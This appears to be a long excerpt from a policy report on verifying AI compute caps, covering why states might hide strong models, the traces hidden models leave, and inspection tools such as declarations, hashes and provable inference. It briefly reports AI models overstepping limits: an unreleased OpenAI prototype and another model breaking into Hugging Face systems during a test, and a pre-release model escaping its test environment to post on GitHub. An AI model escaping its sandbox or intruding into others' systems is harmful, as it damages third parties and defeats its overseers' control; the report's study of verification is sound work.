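If violators nearly always hide their strong models, a verifier learns little from seeing none. How often they would hide them depends partly on what a state gains by showing a strong model or keeping it secret. Political scientists have studied this choice for weapons, and economists have studied it for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

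### What an owner gains either way

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue. Anthropic could hardly spend nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure without customers or investors who expect it to gain them. Users also reveal where a model fails, and a widely discussed model helps a company recruit researchers.

Governments care more about prestige and deterrence. In *Article Review 145*, a review of research on secret weapons, the naval strategist Holmes (2020) argues that peacetime competition is largely about impressions, because countries tend to side with whoever looks likely to win. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will, and the opponent's belief in both. If the opponent has never heard of a model, the last factor is zero, so the model has no deterrent effect.

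Owners may hide a model because it is worth more to them than to any customer. Acharya and Delaney ask why a company would sell rivals a system that can speed up those rivals' research. Owners may also worry about theft. A foreign thief who wants to catch up with the leaders has to steal an internal model, since released models are already months old, and an owner who advertises an internal model alerts thieves to it. Rivals can also imitate a released model by training on its answers.

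An owner may also want to avoid provoking a rival. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that hiding a new system delays an adversary's response. For AI, the response might be export controls on chips, a larger data center program or sabotage. Mahnken adds that a state may want a response, for instance if a rival would waste money defending against something it only partly understands.

### Capabilities that stop working once known

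Some capabilities are useful only while the opponent is unaware of them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast these with tanks and missiles, which still work after an opponent learns about them. Their example is a set of alleged American cyber and electronic techniques for disabling North Korean missiles. If North Korea found out which weaknesses the techniques exploit, it could fix them.

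The owner of such a weapon has no good way to deter anyone with it. An opponent who does not know about the weapon will not fear it. If the owner announces it without details, the opponent may suspect a bluff. A demonstration would prove the weapon is real, but the opponent might also learn from it how to build a countermeasure.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes do better to reveal weapons of this kind, depending on whether the state has another way to do the same job and how easily the opponent could respond. Much of the academic literature concluded that states would always hide such weapons.

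| | The opponent could respond quickly | The opponent would need years |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has no other way to do the job | Hide | Could go either way |
| The owner has several ways to do the job | Could go either way | Reveal |

CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s, belongs in the top left corner. It was meant to interfere with Soviet military command systems, and the United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. The radio intercepts that the Reagan administration published in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, belong in the bottom right corner. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing Soviet procedures would have been slow and expensive.

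In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long sees the most value in revealing clandestine capabilities in peacetime, when a state can influence what its rival decides to build. Long says a state fighting a major war will simply use the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may make the opponent back down, but the opponent can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

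The theory's main case is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, the tracking gave the United States warning of Soviet war plans that it could hardly get elsewhere, and American officials thought the Soviet Union could easily counter it, so they kept it secret. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines. Admirals then discussed the tracking openly in Congress, hoping to convince Moscow that it could not keep up. The theory fits both periods, but a single case chosen by the people who proposed it is limited support.

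Most of a strong AI model's abilities remain useful after a rival learns of them. A rival that discovers a model is skilled at mathematics, for example, can't remove that skill. Cyberattack is different, because a list of unknown flaws in a rival's software loses its value once the rival repairs them. If the state releases the model that found the flaws, the rival can use it to find them too. The theory therefore suggests that states will be more willing to show general strength than strength in cyberattack, so a verifier should be especially wary of assuming that a state with weak public models for cyberattack has nothing better.

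States can also reveal what a capability does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it had stealth aircraft while apparently feeding it misleading technical details. An AI developer can do something similar by publishing a mathematical proof found by an unreleased model. Anyone can check the proof without access to the model. The owner gets some of the prestige of a release, and the verifier gets one piece of evidence about the model, chosen by the owner.

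### Feigning weakness

A state can gain from hiding a capability that would work just as well in the open, because an opponent who knows about it can prepare. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) develops this idea from a puzzle in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea. It could have massed troops openly as a warning, but it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, with orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command estimated that there were at most about 70,000 and launched an offensive, which a Chinese counterattack defeated.

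Slantchev's explanation is a game between a state that knows its own strength and an opponent that does not:

1. The state makes a demand, and the opponent accepts it or goes to war.
2. An opponent that chooses war can first pay for extra forces, which is worth the cost only against a strong state.
3. A large demand shows that the state is strong. If the opponent refuses, the state faces a prepared enemy.
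4. A modest demand brings less if the opponent accepts it, but an opponent that refuses will fight unprepared.

A strong state therefore sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak state would make. To put invented numbers on this, let a strong state have an 80% chance of beating an unprepared opponent and a 50% chance of beating a prepared one. For a weak state, the chances are 40% and 35%. Preparing costs the opponent as much as losing 15 percentage points of its chance of victory. It gains 30 points by preparing against a strong state and only 5 against a weak one, so it should prepare if it puts the probability of facing a strong state above

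(15 − 5) / (30 − 5) = 40%

If the opponent initially sees a 50% chance that the state is strong, a strong state in Slantchev's solution makes the modest demand two-thirds of the time. Out of 100 states, about 33 of the 50 strong ones and all 50 weak ones make that demand, so 33 of the 83 modest demands, or 40%, come from strong states. Seeing no show of strength therefore lowers the opponent's estimate only from 50% to 40%, which is just low enough that the opponent does not prepare.

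A more valuable surprise does not always lead to more deception. If the strong state's chance of winning against an unprepared opponent were 90% instead of 80%, the opponent would prepare at a lower level of suspicion, about 29%. The strong state could then make the modest demand at most 40% of the time without prompting the opponent to prepare.

Slantchev grants that war may have been unavoidable by November, which weakens the Korean case as evidence for this account. If war was unavoidable, China gave up no deterrence by hiding its strength, and its secrecy needs no special explanation.

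Slantchev's argument is also difficult to apply to AI because a model's abilities are unusually easy to prove. A state can let its rival's experts use the model for an afternoon. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that Slantchev's result depends on the strong state being unable to prove its strength without putting itself at a disadvantage. Otherwise, it could prove its strength, make the large demand and have it accepted.

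Lindsey finds that a state may hide its strength even when proof is free, because proof can tell an opponent which defense to choose. If the cost of war is low enough and the opponent thinks the state is unlikely to be strong, the military advantage of keeping the opponent guessing can exceed the better bargain that proof would bring. Free proof does sometimes work, as when a Confederate commander in the American Civil War let his besieged opponent ride along the Confederate lines and count the guns, and the opponent surrendered.

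Weak states can also gain from secrecy in Lindsey's model. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic plan to invade Greece, but they encouraged Germany to fear an invasion there, which drew German forces away from the real target, Sicily. A state with a mediocre AI program might likewise want its rivals to spend money guarding against a strong one. If both strong and weak states have reasons for secrecy, a rival can't safely infer strength or weakness from it.

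### Why silence usually gives a seller away

Economists have argued that this kind of secrecy should not last. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

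Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but not misstate them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavorable, so he does best to tell them everything.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies looking for investors. Suppose five companies have models that would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test. Investors know these scores but not which company has which model, so they value any company that doesn't reveal its score as if its model had the average score of all the unrevealed ones.

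| Who is still silent | Value of a silent company | Who gains by showing its model |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70 | The companies with 80 and 90 |
| 50, 60 and 70 | 60 | The company with 70 |
| 50 and 60 | 55 | The company with 60 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

By the end, four companies have shown their models without any law forcing them to, and everyone knows what the fifth has. A verifier might hope that states would behave the same way, with those that have nothing to hide proving it and suspicion falling on the rest.

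### Why the argument fails for a compute cap

Grossman's seller wants buyers to believe that the box is full, and can prove that it holds at least six apples by producing six. A state under a compute cap wants the verifier to believe that it has no model above a certain strength. Showing weaker models does not prove this, just as producing six apples does not prove that there is no seventh.

Suppose the strongest model a state could build within the cap scores 70. An honest state's best model scores 70. A violator has two models, one scoring 70 and one scoring 90. Both states show the verifier a model that scores 70 and declare that they have nothing stronger, so the verifier gets the same evidence from each.

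Under a cap, the chain of disclosures cannot start, because whoever has the best news has to disclose first. The company with a score of 90 could do this by showing its model, which would separate it from the rest. But a state's best news under a cap is that it has no forbidden model, and an honest state cannot prove this by showing any model it has.

Milgrom notes that his result assumes buyers can verify both each fact the salesman reports and his claim to have reported everything he knows. A verifier who tests models can check the facts a state reports, but not whether the state has reported everything. If the verifier adopted the buyers' suspicion anyway, it would treat every state as a violator. Honest states could not clear themselves by showing models, so they would have less reason to stay honest.

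Milgrom suggests studying cases where buyers cannot verify what information a seller has, but leaves the problem to others. In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye studied a version of it in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Investors in Dye's model do not know whether a company's manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

A variation on the earlier example shows how this stops the collapse of secrecy. Of 100 companies, 50 have tested a new model, with ten companies at each score from 50 to 90. The other 50 have no result yet, and investors value their prospects at 70. If the companies with scores of 50 and 60 stay silent, the average value of a silent company is

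(50 × 70 + 10 × 50 + 10 × 60) / 70 = 65.7

A company with a score of 60 would lose by disclosing it, while one with 70 would still gain. Twenty companies can therefore keep their results secret, compared with one in five before. They can do so only because some others really have nothing to report.

A violator gets similar cover from states that have no secret program. It is better off than Dye's managers, because most of the companies in that example still want to come forward, while no state improves its standing with the verifier by revealing a model that breaks the cap.

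### What an agreement does to the incentives

Without a cap, the reasons for showing a strong model and the reasons for hiding it compete on fairly equal terms. A cap adds a new cost to showing, because a strong model becomes evidence of a breach. A state will show a model if

B − r × L > S

where B is what it gains by showing the model, S is what it gains by keeping it secret, r is the probability that the model leads to a finding of a breach, and L is what such a finding would cost. Before the agreement, r is zero. The table uses invented values: B is 10, S is 6 and L is 20.

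| Model | r | B − r × L | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, before the agreement | 0 | 10 | Shows it |
| Ordinary model trained within the cap | 2% | 9.6 | Shows it |
| Unusually efficient model trained within the cap | 30% | 4 | Hides it |
| Model trained in breach of the cap | 50% | 0 | Hides it |

The cap has removed from view the models that the verifier most needed to see, so finding no violating models is now weaker evidence of compliance. If violators successfully hid their models 20% of the time before the agreement and do so 90% of the time after it, finding nothing now lowers a 10% suspicion of a violation only to 9.1%, whereas before the agreement it would have lowered it to 2.2%.

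The third row shows a problem for honest states. An honest developer with very efficient methods may expect the verifier to overestimate its compute, as outsiders did with Anthropic's. This gives it a reason to hide a legal model or release a weakened version. The verifier is then left with even less evidence, because a hidden strong model would no longer prove that its owner had broken the agreement.

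A cap can also strengthen the older motives for hiding. A stolen model is worth more when nobody may legally train one as good. A rival that learns of a violation may leave the agreement and start its own large training run, which the violator would like to delay. A violator might instead want its rival to know it is ahead, as a deterrent, but it could hint at this in private without giving the verifier anything to test.

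Better rules could offset some of this. If an honest developer could use its training records to explain an unexpectedly strong model without being presumed guilty, r would fall for that developer and it could release the model without too much risk, though a violator would still hide its own.

Whether a state hides a strong model also depends on what the agreement prohibits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but may go on training. A strong model from a declared run breaks no rule, so its owner loses much less by showing it. Daley thinks both states might accept such a bargain if neither expected a small lead to last, and if the harm from rushing to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefit of concealment. A state that expected a large lead to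 bring a lasting advantage would have little reason to join.

An honest state might also refuse to be monitored, so a refusal would not prove guilt. Daley points out that monitoring a data center could expose a state's military work, its bottlenecks and how its best laboratory trains models, and the state might refuse for any of these reasons. Grossman, by contrast, assumes that disclosure has almost no drawbacks.

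### Whether a secret model is worth having

One reply is that a state gains little from a model it cannot use, and that using the model will sooner or later expose it. Holmes makes a related point that even a well-designed weapon is likely to disappoint if nobody may practice with it under realistic conditions. A secret AI program would also give up revenue, as well as the millions of users who help companies find their models' mistakes.

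This is a good reason to doubt that a state would hide a model whose main value was commercial. It is a weaker reason if the model is mainly valuable for research, because a developer can practice with it every day without giving outsiders access. Codebreaking and intelligence analysis also need few users, but running ministries and factories needs many, which would give outsiders more chances to notice the model.

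A state also doesn't need customers to pay for a secret training run. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which a large government could easily afford. Experiments would add to the cost, but a program with no public users would avoid the expense of serving them. The reply therefore shows that a state's gain from a hidden model has some limit, but not that the gain would be too small to tempt it.

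### Two historical cases

Britain's secret work on public-key cryptography is a test of how long a state can hide an intellectual lead. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American researchers independently published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977 and got the credit. GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997.

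Outsiders who judged British cryptography by what Britain published would have missed a lead of about four years. They had no idea that GCHQ had anything to disclose, which is the situation Dye described, so they did not take its silence as bad news. The agency also lacked the usual reasons to publish its work, because it sold nothing and its prestige depended on secrets.

Green and Long's two questions explain GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography less well. The methods still work when everyone knows about them, so revealing them would not have helped an opponent defeat them. GCHQ did have reason to fear imitation, since a foreign government could have used the methods to protect its own messages. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, discusses this risk that a revealed technology will spread. But the methods were public after 1977,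 and GCHQ still kept quiet for another twenty years. Habit is a more likely explanation than calculation, and a verifier who considered only a state's incentives would have underestimated its secrecy.

The comparison with AI is limited because a few mathematicians made the British discoveries without buildings full of chips. A state could hide the idea behind a new training method just as easily, but a large training run leaves much more evidence for outsiders to find.

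The Soviet Union exaggerated its bomber strength at an air show in Moscow in July 1955. According to the usual account, ten new long-range bombers flew past the spectators, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28 aircraft where there were 18. American intelligence later forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these bombers within about five years, but it built roughly a hundred. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts had implied.

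The display fits the theory because the Soviet Union wanted to deter a stronger rival and tried to look stronger than it was. Holmes describes a similar effect at sea, where Soviet warships, with their missiles and antennas on deck, looked more formidable than better American ships. But the bombers also provoked the reaction that, according to Slantchev, strong states try to avoid. In 1956 Congress voted extra money for American bombers, and the Soviet Union ended up facing a larger force than it might have otherwise.

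Under a compute cap, a state would rarely want to look stronger than it is. It might while negotiating the cap, for example to argue for a higher limit. The Soviet trick worked because the hosts decided what the observers saw and the observers could not inspect the aircraft. A verifier who can put its own questions to a model can much more easily catch a state exaggerating, but those questions don't help against a state that hides its best model.

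## Signs that a withheld model leaves

A state that trains a powerful model in secret presumably wants to use it, and use can leave traces that outsiders find without testing the model. Outsiders learned of several withheld models this way in 2026. If such traces were hard to avoid, violators would rarely stay hidden, and a verifier who found no traces would have good evidence of compliance. Whether finding none is good evidence depends on the kind of trace and on how hard the owner tries to avoid it.

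| Trace | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | That a model exists, when it did the work, its field, and a level it reached there | Training compute, number of attempts, number of models |
| Effect on the economy or on other products | An industry or product that is improving unusually fast, and since when | Whether a hidden model is the cause, and if so its strength, its training compute and how many others exist |
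| Security incident | That somebody has a capable model, when it acted, and some of its skill at cyberattack | Usually the owner, and also training compute and number of models |
| Leak or staff account | Whatever the source knows, possibly including compute | Whether the account is true, and what the source does not know |

### Results that the owners chose to publish

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on at most three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic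 says an internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input.

An outsider can conclude that by October 16 Anthropic had a withheld model that was very strong in theoretical computer science. Anthropic's statement on the origin of the result doesn't identify the model or give its training compute. The model may or may not be one of the internal models on the company's loss chart.

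On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, using what Mills describes as an unreleased research version. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs by the next day. Outsiders can therefore check the proof without trusting Anthropic, but they have to rely on the company's account of which model found it and how.

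Both results raised the level of capability Anthropic had shown, although outsiders still could not use the models behind them. The results raise the lower bound on compute much less, because a verifier has no set of models with known compute whose performance on the Riemann hypothesis it can compare.

The size of a result is also a poor guide. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written-out proof was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and gave the length as 60,000. He suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

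A published result can also be the best of many attempts. In August, Anthropic had already asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches. It produced a lesser result about the percentage of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis, and Anthropic described this result as an unintended byproduct.

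The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. His judgment of those approaches may still be right. But anyone who took the August result as the limit of Anthropic's internal models would have been wrong within three months. Professional forecasters did not expect the proof either. Williams cites a survey in which they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of 2026. The Millennium problems are a list of famous open problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

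OpenAI, Anthropic and Alpöge decided what to publish and when, and they had good reasons to want the credit. A state that had broken a compute cap would have had a good reason to keep these results secret.

### Effects on the economy and on other products

Keeping a result secret may require nothing more than not publishing it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a 3-SAT problem has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every combination. Even the better of its two versions needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore could not have made any software run faster, and if OpenAI had kept it secret, outsiders would have had no effect to notice.

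A model that does ordinary work has more visible effects, and Scher and Thiergart's proposal to monitor economic impact relies on them. But those effects have to be large to be detected. Suppose a hidden model does the work of 50,000 people of average productivity in a country with 100 million workers. Output rises by about 0.05%, and statistical offices often revise their growth figures by more than that. The effect would be easier to see if all that work were in one industry, though a verifier would still have to rule out better management, new machinery and the use of a public model as causes.

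A withheld model can also improve its owner's other products, as Behemoth did for the small Llama 4 models. Outsiders knew about Behemoth because Meta announced it. Without such an announcement, a verifier who saw a small model do surprisingly well for its training compute might suspect that a withheld model had helped train it, but an efficient training method would give the same result.

This kind of evidence could become more important if companies keep their strongest models internal. Mills reports that companies could still give outsiders access to these models through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would then have to judge a model by its products alone, and the company would decide how much of the model's ability to put into them.

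### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model powered the agent. The company considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken, or an openly available model without restrictions.

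On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI added that the stronger model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

OpenAI did not plan this display of strength, so the incident lacks the bias of a result that a company picks to impress people. However, outsiders could identify the model only because OpenAI came forward. By then, Hugging Face had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack without finding out whose model it was. If the model had belonged to a state that stayed silent, investigators might still be choosing between two wrong explanations.

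Even with OpenAI's help, outsiders learned little about the prototype's strength. They know it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by how much, and they cannot easily tell what each model contributed to the incident. The number of incidents also doesn't show how many models OpenAI has withheld. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate case one day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The same model could have been involved in both incidents.

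The prototype never appeared in public, so it is also a counterexample to the assumption that an owner shows every model within some maximum delay.

### Leaks and staff accounts

People who work on a secret program can reveal facts that outsiders can't learn from a theorem or a break-in, such as how many models there are and how many chips trained them. They can also connect pieces of evidence that outsiders already have. For example, Mills's Axios report attributes the Riemann proof, solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems and the Hugging Face incident to unreleased models.

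Large programs should leak more than small ones. If each of N people has a probability q of revealing the program in a given year, independently of the others, then

P(at least one leak in a year) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, a program of 100 people has a 10% chance of a leak that year, a program of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a program of 5,000 is almost certain to leak. But each person's chance of leaking is much lower in a state that watches its researchers and imprisons those who talk. At 0.01% per person, the chance of a leak from a program of 1,000 falls to 10%. Protected channels for whistleblowers are an attempt to raise each person's chance of leaking.

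A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. A dismissed employee may exaggerate, and a government may plant a false story. An honest source can still be badly informed, because secret programs usually divide staff into groups that know little about one another. Someone who reports the score of the state's best model can vouch only for the best model they know of.

### How a careful state stays quiet

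OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to millions of people and compete for prestige, so they have many occasions to leave traces. A state hiding a breach can restrict its model to uses that need few people and produce nothing for the public:

- In AI research, the model's output is code and training methods, which the program uses itself.
- In intelligence, the state can invent another explanation for what it knows. In the Second World War, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane to be seen over an enemy convoy that codebreakers had already located, so that the enemy would blame the plane.
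- In weapons work, foreign observers may eventually see the weapon, perhaps years later, but seeing it does not tell them that a model helped design it.

The computers doing this work need not attract attention either. Generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter that the model uses. If the model behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm used a trillion parameters per token (an assumption made only to get a rough figure), its 14 million tokens took

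14 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹² = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this is about 19 hours on one H100. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, and the figure leaves out the work of reading inputs. But even a hundred times as much computation would take 100 chips less than a day, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. For a verifier watching power lines and data centers, training is easier to detect than running the finished model, and a state that trained a model unnoticed could then run it almost invisibly.

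Even a state that takes these precautions may have an accident like OpenAI's, and some governments may not be disciplined enough to take them. The objection that use leaves traces is therefore much stronger against a state that wants to run its economy on a hidden model than against one that wants only a few hundred researchers and analysts to have it.

A state that wants to publish a result can do so anonymously, and it is hard to tell from a theorem alone who or what proved it. Hours after Alpöge announced an unreleased model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it holds up, a person will have proved the same theorem as the model. Had either proof appeared anonymously, the theorem alone would not have shown whether AI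 was involved.

The form of a proof can suggest that AI wrote it. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, so few readers would think humans wrote it. But a state could have its mathematicians rewrite a proof and sign it. Even if readers recognized the work of AI, they would still have to decide whether it came from a state's secret model, a company's internal model or a public model used by someone skilled.

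### Whether rivals can observe each other's progress

Traces of a withheld model matter for deterrence as well as for compute caps. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying, but only if rivals can notice such a project in time.

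Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a major power that believes its survival is at stake will spend heavily on watching its rivals, and that it can track their chips, their data centers and the professional activities of their scientists. They also consider it relatively easy to spy on an AI project by hacking. They expect AI to help with verification in the more distant future, when development may need fewer computers or take place at more sites.

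AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, accepts much of this framework but expects states to make two kinds of error. They could miss a real program, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more chips and is far harder to see. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and a state that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker. States could also raise a false alarm. In the commentary's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, but the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service.

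The commentary's main example of a development that governments missed is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took fewer resources than comparable American ones and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. This is reasonable evidence that governments overlook algorithmic progress, but weaker evidence that they would miss a secret state program, since intelligence services would presumably try harder to find one than to find a private company's next product. The commentary also points out that China may be able to observe American AI more easily than the United States can observe Chinese AI. Security at American labs is poor, while Chinese firms have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate, although many of them publish their models' weights.

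A state that watches others for secret programs can miss fewer of them if it accepts more false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 states have a secret program, and the observer can choose how much evidence to require before raising an alarm. The detection rates here are invented.

| Evidence required | Programs detected | Programs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
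| Little | 90 | 10 | 360 | 20% |
| Moderate | 60 | 40 | 90 | 40% |
| Much | 20 | 80 | 9 | 69% |

How accurate the observation must be depends on the response to an alarm. A verifier can respond by asking questions or requesting an inspection. If three out of five alarms are false, as in the middle row, the verifier wastes some effort and annoys some honest states. Under MAIM the response is sabotage, and that error rate could start a war. The critics' objections are therefore stronger against deterrence than they would be against an agreement that uses traces to decide where to inspect.

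Deterrence also requires states to hold back when their rivals have no dangerous project, but traces cannot show that a rival has none. Outsiders learned in July 2026 that OpenAI had a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in November that Anthropic had one that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Each discovery raised the lower bound on how capable the company's best model was, but neither ruled out a stronger model that had not yet proved a theorem or broken into a system. A government that finds no trace of a superhuman model in a rival state likewise has no upper bound on what the rival has, and must decide how far to trust it without one.

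## Access and rules that would bring withheld models into view

An agreement could give a verifier evidence that public models and accidental traces do not. It could require states to declare their strongest internal models and submit them for testing, and it could let inspectors account for the chips needed to train any hidden model. A state can leave a model out of its declaration, but chip accounting does not depend on which models the state declares. It can therefore put an upper bound on the state's compute, though only for the chips the verifier knows about.

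### Duties to declare internal models

If Anthropic had declared its internal model from November, a verifier could have started from an AECI score of 186.3 instead of 179.4, the score of its best public model.

Existing laws require much less than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using such models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic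 spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

SB 53 does not require developers to list their internal models or report those models' scores. Its definition of a frontier model also excludes any model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable it is. This would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026 if, as McCandlish stated, they took less compute than that. A developer with efficient methods could therefore use a very strong model internally without having to give California an assessment of it.

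The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they must give the authorities a full report on a model only when they place it on the EU market. A model that a company uses only for its own research, and never sells, may not be covered by the Act at all.

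Both sets of rules bind companies. The AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, and California cannot regulate a foreign government's laboratory. An international agreement would need to require states to declare every model above a certain score or amount of compute, whoever trained it. It would also need a date from which to count the deadline for declaring a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one that METR found useful at Anthropic, the day a model became available to most employees. This date exists even for a model that is never released to the public.

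A state that has broken the cap can still declare its second-best model, but the duty to declare makes a hidden model easier to punish. Without that duty, a verifier who learns of a secret model has to prove that training it took too much compute, which is hard because its efficiency is uncertain. The duty makes an undeclared model a breach in itself, so a leaked copy of the weights could be enough to prove a violation without any estimate of compute.

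### Checking that the tested model is the right one

A state that declares a model could still hand inspectors a different one. To rule this out, the verifier has to connect the declared training run, the test, and the model's everyday use.

Inspectors can use a *hash*, a short string calculated from a file, to check that the file they are testing is the one the state declared. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The state records the hash when training ends, and inspectors recalculate it before the test. They also need to be sure that the computer running the test loads that file. *Summary*, an online digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, suggests using trusted execution environments, protected parts of a chip that can prove which software they are running. It warns that today's chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

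Connecting the file to everyday use is harder because a model may answer millions of questions a day on thousands of chips. Anthropic published a prototype for this, called FlashProve. A provider first commits to a particular model and can then produce a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from it. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which presents the prototype, suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

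These proofs take a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If that means a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as the answer itself, proving every answer would be impractical, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7–9.5% to the total. The verifier would have to pick which answers to check after the model had given them. Otherwise, the state could use the declared model for those answers and another model for the rest.

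Inspectors need records of the training run to link a model to it. Developers normally save copies of the weights during training. Inspectors can pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on hardware that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same result, within the small differences that chips introduce. If they do, the declared compute for that stretch is probably right.

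Together, these checks could establish that the state trained, tested and used the model it declared. A violator with one legal and one illegal model could pass all of them with the legal one.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic is a useful trial of inside access, though it was meant to measure how fast AI research was accelerating, not to check a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

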